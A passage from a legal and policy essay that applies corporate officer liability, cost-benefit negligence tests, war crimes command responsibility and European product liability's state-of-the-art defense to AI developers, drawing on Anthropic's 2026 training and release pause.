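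That is some indirect evidence that Burger did not mean "objectively impossible" to include the option of closing down. The contrast between the two statutes is better evidence. In the air pollution debate, the Senate considered whether to impose deadlines "possible or not", and Congress settled on three years for the standards that protect health. The food and drug statute has nothing comparable. A judge who convicted an officer for failing to shut down his business would be reading that duty into a general ban on dirty food.

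### How much cost is too much?

Most precautions require much less than closing the business, and people usually argue about their cost. *Park* does not weigh expense. Other areas of law do, but their tests differ enough that a safeguard required under one can be optional under another.

Suppose that a developer's model causes four serious incidents a year, each doing $20 million of harm. A new safeguard would cut the number to one, preventing $60 million of harm a year. The developer first believes the safeguard would cost $50 million a year, then learns that it would cost $100 million.

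The most lenient test for the developer comes from American negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking precautions (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. In the example, the safeguard reduces expected harm by $60 million, so the developer must adopt it if it costs $50 million and may refuse it if it costs $100 million. If the developer refuses, the four incidents continue, and under negligence law the victims may have to bear the losses themselves.

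British workplace law often requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), after the unsupported side of a mine roadway fell and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The test favors safety, because an employer may leave out a precaution only if it can prove that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which the Coal Board could not do.

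At $100 million, the safeguard costs about 1.7 times the harm it prevents. That is disproportionate, but hard to call grossly disproportionate. British regulators have no fixed ratio for deciding this. Evidence at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station suggested that, for risks to the public, costs could reach between two and ten times the benefits before they became excessive. By that measure, the developer would have to pay for the safeguard if it cost up to $120 million, and possibly if it cost more.

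The American law on workplace health is stricter still. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), cotton companies challenged a limit on the dust that causes brown lung disease. They argued that the regulating agency first had to show the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. The statute required protection "to the extent feasible", and Justice William Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court, took "feasible" to mean capable of being done. Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health first, so the agency did not have to weigh them again. Cost mattered only if it threatened the industry as a whole, even though some weaker companies might close.

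Under this test, the $60 million figure is irrelevant. The developer must adopt the safeguard at either price as long as the AI industry can afford it, and the largest AI companies could certainly afford $100 million a year. A small developer might not be able to, but the requirement could still count as feasible even if that developer went out of business.

| Test | Safeguard at $50 million | Safeguard at $100 million | Must the developer stop, to prevent the last incident? |
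|---|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | Required | Not required | Only if the model is worth less than the harm it does |
| Reasonably practicable (*Edwards*) | Required | Probably required | Only if the sacrifice is not grossly disproportionate |
| Feasible (*Donovan*) | Required | Required if the industry can bear it | No, if that means closing the industry |
| The prosecution's argument in *Hata* | Required | Required | Yes |

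The tests differ most in the last column, because even the best safeguard in the example leaves one incident a year. If that safeguard costs $50 million a year, running the model costs society $70 million a year, including $20 million for the remaining incident. Someone applying Hand's reasoning would shut the model down only if it were worth less than that to the company and its users combined. If the safeguard costs $100 million, it is cheaper to go without it and suffer four incidents, so the threshold rises to their $80 million cost. A popular chatbot would easily be worth more than either amount. In practice, courts in negligence cases seldom consider whether the defendant should have been in that business at all, and mostly consider how carefully it ran the business.

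These calculations require knowing how often incidents happen and how much harm they do, but the worst possible AI incidents have never happened. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $100 billion disaster, and the safeguard would halve this chance. The safeguard would then be worth another $50 million a year, bringing the total benefit to $110 million and making even the $100 million safeguard compulsory under Hand's formula. If the chance is really 1 in 100,000, the extra benefit is only $500,000 and the safeguard is optional again. Nobody can currently measure a risk that small, so a developer who prefers not to pay can usually find an estimate to justify that choice. The test in *Donovan* is less open to this problem because it does not require putting a price on the harm.

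Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, favors a standard near the lenient end. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies should answer for the damage they do when they have not taken reasonable care, which is the standard Hand's formula is meant to express. An officer charged under *Park* would face a harder test, since he could not answer a charge that he had the power to prevent the violation by saying that prevention cost more than it was worth. Cost could still matter if a judge followed Caffrey and considered whether the officer took extraordinary care, because even an extraordinarily careful person doesn't spend without limit. No judge in these cases has said where that limit is.

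### Stopping by degrees

A developer has more ways to stop than Hata had. It can have its model refuse a particular kind of request, or it can restrict access, for instance by offering certain abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked. It can also delay a release until its safeguards improve, or not train the model at all.

Each step on this list requires a company to give up much more than the one before. Refusing to discuss how to enhance a virus inconveniences a few researchers, while canceling a model deprives everyone of any good it would have done. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless. Much therefore depends on which activity a prosecutor says the officer should have suspended. Most jurors would find it extreme to say that the company should have stopped selling chatbots, but not that it should have stopped the chatbot from answering questions about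 weapons until the problem was fixed, which resembles telling Hata to move his rice until the cage arrived. An executive who claims that no technique could make the answers safe should therefore expect the reply that the company could have stopped giving them.

Anthropic has recently shown that a leading developer can also use the more expensive options. On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) announced two separate measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which some news reports treated as one. One was a delay in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. According to the passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic pushed back the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to make the model's parameters harder to steal and to improve the model's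 alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The other measure concerned models that already existed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The pause would last until it had improved its misuse classifiers, filters that detect people trying to use a model for harm, because these were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

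The release pause is almost exactly what the prosecution thought Hata should have done. Anthropic found that its filters were not good enough and held back the product until it had better ones. However, the pause applies only to new models and leaves those already on the market in use.

Anthropic also gave something up by delaying. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7%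 when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of what a delay costs in the long run, but it doesn't support the claim that delay would ruin a company.

This makes it hard for an officer in court to claim that delay was impossible. McLaughlin held the later, cleaner state of Gel Spice's warehouse against its president because it showed what the company could do. If Anthropic released a future model too early, a prosecutor could use its earlier delay against Amodei in the same way. The delay would be harder to use against the head of another company, which might have less money or more impatient investors, although neither would make delay impossible in Burger's sense.

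Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He means that one company cannot stop the rest of the world, and that he would not want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first. He can't mean that Anthropic is unable to stop, because in the same sentence he says that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments.

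Others think the condition for stopping has already been met. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he took Amodei to be proposing to slow down to 50. The second essay also offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. After reading it, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been more accurate, and that the driver needs to stop the car. He is making the prosecution's argument in *Hata*, with much higher stakes, that a driver who can't see the edge can't use the lack of a safe speed as a defence.

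### If rivals carry on

The obvious objection to stopping is that it may not prevent any harm. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone at once.

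Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on the objection in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and only a 60% chance if one of its rivals does. Then stopping alone is a bad bet, even for a company that thinks its own work has a 20% chance of ending badly. The argument works only if the first number is higher than the second, and the head of every AI company has an incentive to believe that their own company is the safer one.

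The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is postponing one training run, and the rest of its research continues.

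The 14-day waiting period would cause more delay, because it would recur with each new model. Lifland estimates that if it stayed in force throughout the rapid progress the group expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay would be short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

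These forecasts are very uncertain, and they don't measure what Anthropic said the delay was meant to achieve. Six weeks of security work could make one model much harder to steal even if it barely changed the date when the first dangerous model appeared anywhere. A prosecutor would care about harm from that one model, while someone worried about the future of humanity might reasonably care more about the date.

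One reply to the objection is that it underestimates how much rivals depend on the leaders. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their own models partly on the answers of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and some may steal algorithms or whole models. If the American models are weaker, there is less to copy. This is a good reason for a law that slows every American developer, but a weaker one for a single company to stop alone, because its rivals could copy from another American company instead.

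Amodei replies instead that one company's example can change what the others do. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. That is plausible for practices that are cheap to copy, but a long delay is expensive, and a rival that ignores it may gain customers. Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

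The objection may have merit as policy, but it is a weak defense in court. The officer doctrine concerns violations by the officer's own company, and an officer who could have prevented those was not powerless, regardless of what others were doing. Rivals would matter more under a cost test that counted harm to society as a whole. In the earlier example, suppose that two of the three incidents prevented by the safeguard would happen on a rival's model instead, because the people who wanted to misuse the first model would switch. The safeguard would then save society only $20 million, and would not be worth buying even at $50 million. A judge would be unlikely to accept that calculation. Hata could not have defended the droppings on his rice by proving that his customers would otherwise have bought contaminated rice from another warehouse.

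## How have war crimes courts judged whether a commander took all feasible measures?

Military commanders can face a charge much like the one against Hata. Under command responsibility, a rule of international criminal law, a superior can be guilty of crimes he neither committed nor ordered. According to *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, he is responsible only if he had authority over the people who committed the crimes, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, was able to prevent them, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or punish them.

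Treaties differ in how they word a commander's duty. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers superiors who "did not take all feasible measures within their power" (ICRC, *Article 86*). The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent war crimes court in The Hague, requires "all necessary and reasonable measures". The Protocol does not define "feasible", but a 1980 agreement on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If the word has the same meaning for commanders, a general may weigh a precaution against the success of his campaign, whereas *Donovan* did not allow the cotton companies to weigh precautions against their profits.

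### Yamashita's lost army

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before the American invasion. Over the following months, Japanese troops murdered and raped civilians on a huge scale, especially in Manila. After the surrender, an American military commission tried Yamashita for failing to control them. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the crimes or even known of them. He argued that he had ordered his army out of Manila, and that naval troops he could barely reach did most of the killing there.

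The commission sentenced him to death, and in February 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court refused by six votes to two to intervene. According to the case summary on Justia, the law of war obliges a commander to do what he appropriately can to keep his soldiers from violating it. The justices considered only whether the commission had authority to try him and did not review the evidence, so they did not decide what measures that duty required. The commission's short verdict did not make clear whether it thought he had known of the crimes, so lawyers still argue whether it applied something close to strict liability.

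Justice Frank Murphy dissented, as he had in *Dotterweich*. Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the *Dotterweich* decision, joined the majority. Murphy objected that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and break up his units, and were now condemning him for the disorder they had caused. Yamashita was hanged that month. His case is the usual warning against presuming that a commander had control without checking how much he had.

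### Material ability

Čelebići was a prison camp in central Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serb detainees in 1992. Guards murdered, tortured and raped some of them. In its 1998 judgment on the camp, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior could be held responsible for subordinates' crimes only if he had "effective control" over the offenders, meaning the material ability to prevent their crimes or punish them.

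Material ability depends on facts rather than titles. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić because he was running the camp, although his lawyers argued that no document had appointed him its commander. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area, because he had no authority over the guards. In 2001 the tribunal's appeal judges upheld this approach and ruled that even substantial influence is not enough without effective control.

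The trial judges also wrote that international law cannot oblige a superior to do the impossible, but they added that lacking a legal power does not by itself prove a superior was unable to act. A camp commander with no formal right to discipline guards might still be able to report them to someone who has it.

### What Bemba did about his soldiers

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a political party with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighboring Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians. Bemba was based in Congo.

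In *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2016), trial judges at the International Criminal Court convicted Bemba even though he had responded to reports of crimes by soldiers of his Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC). He warned his troops in a speech, set up inquiries, had some soldiers court-martialed and wrote to the United Nations representative, but the judges found all this grossly inadequate. One inquiry questioned no suspects about murder and did not follow up reports of rape, and only seven soldiers went on trial, for stealing minor items and small sums of money. A second inquiry looked only into looting and did not go beyond the border town of Zongo. A mission to the town of Sibut interviewed residents while armed MLC soldiers moved among them. The judges concluded that Bemba's main aim was to protect the MLC's image.

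They said he could also have trained and supervised his soldiers properly, investigated in earnest, issued clearer orders, moved troops away from civilians, dismissed officers who committed or condoned crimes, and shared information with the Central African authorities. He could also have brought the troops home, which he first considered in November 2002, four months before he did it.

### Why the appeal judges acquitted him

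Two years later, the appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two. In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the majority cited *Čelebići* for the principle that a commander's duty extends only as far as his material ability. They added that he need not take every measure available to him. He may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, including the effect on military operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that he can reasonably expect to prevent or repress the crimes.

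The majority also objected to the trial judges' list because, with hindsight, anyone can think of things a commander might have tried, and the commander will find such suggestions "very difficult to disprove". A court must instead identify a specific measure that a reasonably diligent commander in his position would have taken, based on what he knew or should have known at the time. The accused does not have to show that he did enough, and he must have fair notice of the measures he is accused of not taking. Prosecutors had never told Bemba that he should have moved his soldiers away from civilians, so he had no chance to argue that this would have exposed them to friendly fire.

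The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's difficulties as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. One witness had said that investigators worked with Central Africans who could help with addresses, language and local contacts. The majority admitted that these difficulties had not stopped Bemba from investigating, but thought they limited what the court could expect of him.

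They also thought he had been blamed too readily for the failings of his inquiries. Flaws in an independent inquiry count against a commander only if they were serious, he knew about them, and he had the authority and practical ability to correct them. A commander's wish to protect his army's reputation does not make a measure inadequate.

Monageng and Hofmański would have upheld Bemba's conviction (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*). They pointed out that the trial judges had considered the problem of distance and had good reason to reject it, since two of Bemba's missions had worked inside the Central African Republic at the height of the operation. His use of local staff showed that he could overcome this difficulty. They also doubted that a court can avoid hypotheticals, since what a commander "should have done" is as hypothetical as what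 he "could have done". They thought it irrelevant whose fault a failed inquiry was, because a commander whose measure produces poor results has to try another if one is available.

The dissent is more convincing on distance. The main obstacle the majority described was the need for guides and interpreters, and Bemba's own inquiry had found them. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that commanders could escape their duties by staying far from their troops. The majority's point about hindsight is stronger, because a list of untried measures does not by itself show that a careful person would have tried any of them. But an expert quoted in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thought the majority's standard was "quite low" for a statute that requires "all" necessary measures. The ruling is also a weak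 precedent, since one of the three majority judges endorsed only the "essence" of its reasons.

Before the hearing in *Bemba*, the appeal judges asked both sides whether a commander who learns of crimes must withdraw his troops, and whether it matters that he would then probably lose the war. The majority's judgment did not answer either question. The Ninth Circuit avoided a similar question in *Hata*, about suspending the business.

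### Would a food company president do better as a general?

In *Čelebići*, the appeal judges held that a superior's failure to find out about his subordinates' crimes is not a crime in itself. To be liable, he must have had information that put him on notice. Joseph Dotterweich, a drug company president convicted over a shipment of weak digitalis, would probably have been acquitted under that test, because he had no sign that the drug was weak. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction, and Justice Frankfurter thought it enough that people in his position could have informed themselves.

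The ICC's test, "knew or should have known", is arguably stricter, but Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, two of the judges who acquitted Bemba, read it cautiously. Their *Separate opinion* compares a commander who should have known to a doctor who has seen symptoms but not yet made a diagnosis. They wrote that every military operation carries a generic risk of crime, which calls only for general measures such as discipline and training. A commander has to do more when he learns of a specific risk or a pattern of crimes by particular soldiers.

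By that reasoning, an AI executive would not be on notice merely because she knew that some user would someday get a dangerous answer. She would be on notice if a test report showed her that her company's model reliably explains how to make a particular poison. She might also face a more lenient test than Bemba did, because she is a civilian. Under the ICC's statute, if civilian superiors did not know of their subordinates' crimes, prosecutors must prove that they "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes, whereas under *Park* prosecutors need not prove knowledge.

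The two bodies of law are closer on control, and Delalić was acquitted for much the same reason as Andre Engel of Gel Spice. They differ more on delegation. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison thought a senior commander may generally rely on the officers below him, provided he monitors them and replaces or supports any who can't control their troops, but the court in *Starr* expected a corporate officer to anticipate that his delegates would fail.

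An AI executive would have trouble arguing, as Bemba did, that she was remote from events. His investigators had to travel through a war zone to find out what had happened. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can often search a record of the conversations, although it may have promised some customers not to keep one. The argument is stronger when customers run the model on their own machines.

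The greatest difference is in how much a defendant has to do and who has to prove it. Barry Engel had to produce evidence of extraordinary care before the government had to name a precaution he had missed, whereas the majority in *Bemba* would have wanted the precaution named first. Engel might still have lost under that approach, because the government could have pointed to a hole in a door that was left open for four months. Hata would probably have lost too, because his judges named a specific precaution, the wire cage.

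The number of violations also matters. The International Criminal Court majority reasoned that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might still have been adequate for the 20 behind a conviction. Monageng and Hofmański thought a court had to judge the measures against all the crimes, and noted evidence of between 500 and 815 reported victims of murder and rape. An AI executive charged over one conversation would prefer the majority's view, because prosecutors could not rely on thousands of other bad answers to show that her safeguards were inadequate. They would have to explain what should have stopped the one she was charged over.

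### From soldiers to machines

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that command responsibility would not work for fully autonomous weapons, because the rule depends on a subordinate's crime and a machine can't form criminal intent or suffer punishment. In 2017, the law professor Peter Margulies instead proposed adapting the rule. His "dynamic diligence" approach would require commanders to keep reassessing how a weapon behaves and adjusting the limits on its use.

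Both proposals focus on the military that uses the weapon. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Marta Bo writes about the programmers of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. She thinks the law has focused too much on users. Her example is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the driver but federal investigators faulted both the driver and the company.

Bo argues that a court should ask whether the programmer is a direct perpetrator, rather than a commander, because people commit crimes with an AI system, which cannot commit them itself. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and the risk must have fallen within his "functional obligations", roughly the things his job required him to deal with. The programmer may be responsible if a car hits someone because its algorithm for recognizing objects was badly designed, but Bo thinks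 he arguably could not have foreseen a collision caused by mislabeled training data.

That is fair to an engineer who received the data from another team. It would not excuse the head of the company, who decides whether anyone checks the labels and should expect some of them to be wrong. Bo acknowledges that it is hard to single out one person when many contribute to such a system. This is less of a problem under the officer doctrine, which applies to the person with authority to prevent the harm, whoever wrote the code.

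### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison with commanders works best after a model's release, when reports of harm reach the company, the chief executive orders an investigation, and the staff propose a fix. A court could examine her response much as the ICC's judges examined Bemba's. It could ask whether the investigators looked into the most serious complaints or only the minor ones, whether anyone acted on their findings, and what she did if the first fix failed.

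But she could not be convicted as a commander for what the model did, because no subordinate committed a crime. The officer doctrine avoids this problem because it can hold an officer liable for something that has no intentions, such as Dotterweich's tablets.

The commander's duty to punish does not apply well to AI developers. Courts expect commanders to punish offenders partly to deter other soldiers. Unlike a commander dealing with a soldier, a developer can directly change a model's behavior by retraining it or stop that behavior by switching the model off, though a retrained model may still misbehave.

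The most important difference is that a developer makes the model it supervises and shapes its character. A commander receives adults whose characters other people have shaped, which is part of why the law tolerates a generic risk that some of them will commit crimes. A developer can also test its model in thousands of dangerous situations before release, which no commander could do with soldiers. It therefore has a weaker claim to the allowance that Van den Wyngaert and Morrison made for generic risk.

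The same two judges argued that a commander who fails to act does not cause his soldiers' crimes, because he only leaves an existing risk unchanged. A developer that releases a dangerous model has usually created the risk or added to it. How much it added depends on what people could already do without the model. There is less reason to blame the developer for a recipe that anyone can find in a library than for one the model derived itself.

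## Which state of the art is a developer measured against?

Before a court can decide whether a developer did everything feasible, it has to decide which techniques count. "State of the art" means the knowledge and techniques available at a given time, but lawyers use the phrase loosely. It can mean what most companies in an industry do, the best technique any company uses, or the most advanced knowledge that exists, even if no company has used it.

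Suppose most chatbot developers filter users' questions to catch people who want to make poisons. One developer also checks every answer before sending it. A university group has published a method that catches still more of these exchanges by reading the activity inside the model, but no company has adopted it. A developer that filters only the questions keeps up with common practice, but it is behind the best technique in use and further behind the most advanced knowledge.

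### A whole industry can lag

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of radio weather forecasts. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* missed the forecasts because the only radios on board belonged to the crews and did not work. The owner did not supply radios to its tugs, but only one towing line on the coast did.

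In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though carrying them was not yet standard practice. He wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable care but never defines it, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

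The decision is narrower than that famous sentence. Hand noted that tugs had no settled custom of carrying radios, since some did and others did not. He reasoned that when some owners have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". The tug owner therefore lost for falling short of the best technique already in use. In the filter example, Hand's ruling is good authority that the developer should have checked its answers, as a rival already did, but weaker authority for requiring the university's method, which nobody had tried in a product.

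*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) applies the case to AI. It argues that because American courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice, voluntary standards could already carry legal weight. Its main example is the American standards agency NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. English negligence law is more lenient towards producers. According to *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability* (Howells, 1999), a producer who ignored a risk that others in the industry also ignored would escape liability, unless they were all behaving wholly unreasonably.

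The officer doctrine requires more than reasonable care. Common practice did not protect the tug owner, who was held only to reasonable care, so an AI executive can't expect it to protect her.

### The most advanced knowledge

European product law sets a higher standard. Under a 1985 directive, a maker must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not at fault. It is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation could not have revealed the defect. Britain's version of this defense depended on what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued Britain, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into negligence.

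The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would misapply the rule, but the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) settled what the defense means. The test is the state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than industry practice. The law presumes that the maker had this knowledge, provided only that it was accessible.

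Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, had said that a single scientist's warning is enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if every other scientist disagrees. But he thought a European manufacturer need not know about research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

Howells describes the stages of a discovery: someone makes it, a minority believes it, then the majority does, and eventually only cranks deny it. He says negligence liability begins at the last stage and European product liability much earlier, once someone has published the discovery, even if most experts still reject it.

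The European defense covers defects that a producer could not have discovered, but not known defects that it could not cure. This distinction decided *A & Others v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case about patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions. About one bag of blood in 100 carried the virus. The blood authorities knew this but argued that they could not have found the virus in any particular bag. Mr Justice Burton ruled that a producer who knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product does so "at his own risk". Germany's highest civil court had reached the same result over a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The factory used seven inspections, but the danger of reusable fizzy-drink bottles was already known. An Amsterdam court, however, accepted the defense in 1999 for blood carrying HIV that no practical test could have caught.

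By Burton's reasoning, a developer couldn't use the defense on the grounds that nobody could have predicted a particular dangerous answer, because developers have long known that their models sometimes give such answers. The defense would cover only a kind of failure that nobody had yet discovered.

An officer pleading impossibility, by contrast, can admit that she knew about the danger and still argue that no technique would have prevented it. Burton was deciding who should pay for an injury, a liability that a company can insure against, and nobody in his court faced prison.

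### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to excuse asbestos companies even if they could not have discovered the danger. Workers and widows had sued over exposure going back to the 1930s. The companies said that until the 1960s doctors believed asbestos endangered only textile mill workers, who breathed far more of the dust than people handling insulation. A Texas judge had concluded that the industry could have known by the mid-1930s, but the New Jersey court assumed that the companies' version was true and still ruled against them.

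They reasoned that strict liability, unlike negligence, depends on whether a company's product was safe rather than on what the company did, and the asbestos was unsafe whatever anyone knew. They denied that they were requiring the impossible, since they were only making the company compensate the people its product had hurt. They also borrowed a question from Dean Keeton, a legal scholar, who asked why a company that is liable for a risk only a genius could have discovered should not be liable for an equally great risk that nobody could have discovered.

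That is a fair challenge to the European rule, which already holds companies liable for dangers they had little chance of finding. The best answer is probably that a company can improve its chances of finding knowledge that exists somewhere by reading journals and hiring people who understand them.

The same court retreated two years later. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had turned a small child's teeth gray, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that drug makers must warn of dangers they know about or should know about from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". It also limited the asbestos ruling to the circumstances of that case. Howells doubts that the asbestos ruling represents current American law, although the court was still describing its holding in 2020.

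The asbestos ruling would be of little use to a prosecutor, because it rests on the idea that someone has to bear the cost of an injury and that it should be the company rather than the victim. Convicting an officer does not compensate anyone, and Chief Justice Burger excused officers from doing what is objectively impossible.

### How updates extend the European defense's deadline

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union (2024) acknowledged that developments including AI had caused legal uncertainty under the old directive, particularly over what counts as a "product". The new directive expressly counts software as a product.

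The old defense depended on what anyone could have discovered when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new one also takes into account what could have been discovered while the product remained within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply software updates.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027. In June, researchers publish a previously unsuspected way of phrasing questions that defeats its safeguards. In September, someone uses it and a person is hurt. Under the old rule, the developer could argue that the weakness was undiscoverable in January. Under the new one, that should no longer be enough, because the developer could still have updated the model after June. The directive joins the two dates with "or", so a developer might argue that it only has to show the weakness was undiscoverable in January, but that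 reading would make the added words almost pointless.

The directive also limits the defence, normally available to makers, that a defect probably arose after release. A developer that still controls its model can't use this defence if the defect was caused by its software, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the model safe.

Models on sale before 9 December stay under the old directive, but later changes may bring them under the new one. DataGuidance explains that the law treats a product as newly marketed if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it.

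The rules could differ between countries for two reasons. First, the directive takes effect through national laws, which governments have to pass by 9 December. If a country misses that deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Second, governments may withdraw the defense, as Luxembourg and Finland did under the old directive. Countries that already have such rules may keep them if they notify the Commission by 9 December. New rules withdrawing the defense must be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific categories of product. A country could try to withdraw it for AI models under those conditions.

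### What the AI Act means by the phrase

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "state of the art" for two groups of systems. Kierans and colleagues explain that systems are classed as "high-risk" mainly because of how they are used, for example in hiring or law enforcement, while general-purpose models are classed as having "systemic risk" because of what they can do. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 calculations.

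The Act's requirements for high-risk systems take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. This phrase suggests knowledge that the field already accepts, which is Howells's last stage and far from the case of Tesauro's lone scientist. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This requirement omits "generally acknowledged", but experts take time to agree on a standard, so standardized protocols may not yet include the newest test.

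The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can choose to sign, is more demanding. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to a state-of-the-art safety framework, the developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The chapter uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which is close to the European court's "most advanced level". But for safeguards, the chapter mostly requires "appropriate" measures, and best practice can qualify if it is good enough for the risk. A developer could therefore need a framework at the forefront of the field but be allowed to use a fairly ordinary filter.

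### Knowledge inside one laboratory

Much of what people know about frontier models is unpublished, because the companies that train them also do much of the research on them. Burton thought the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal might be unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory, though he did not have to decide the point. On that view, a developer is not measured against what a rival secretly knows. This seems right, since the developer could not have found it out, however vigilant it was.

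The European test is harder to apply when a company keeps its knowledge of a defect secret. Read literally, the test ignores what a particular company knew, so a developer might argue that its unpublished finding was not accessible knowledge. A judge would probably not be persuaded, because the finding was accessible to the one company that needed it, and a company can hardly prove that a defect was undiscoverable after discovering it. The rule in *Feldman* avoids this problem by covering whatever the maker actually knew.

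An officer's claim that the report never reached her would be no better a defense. Dotterweich was convicted despite his ignorance, which he could have remedied, and an AI executive can likewise ask her own researchers what they have found.

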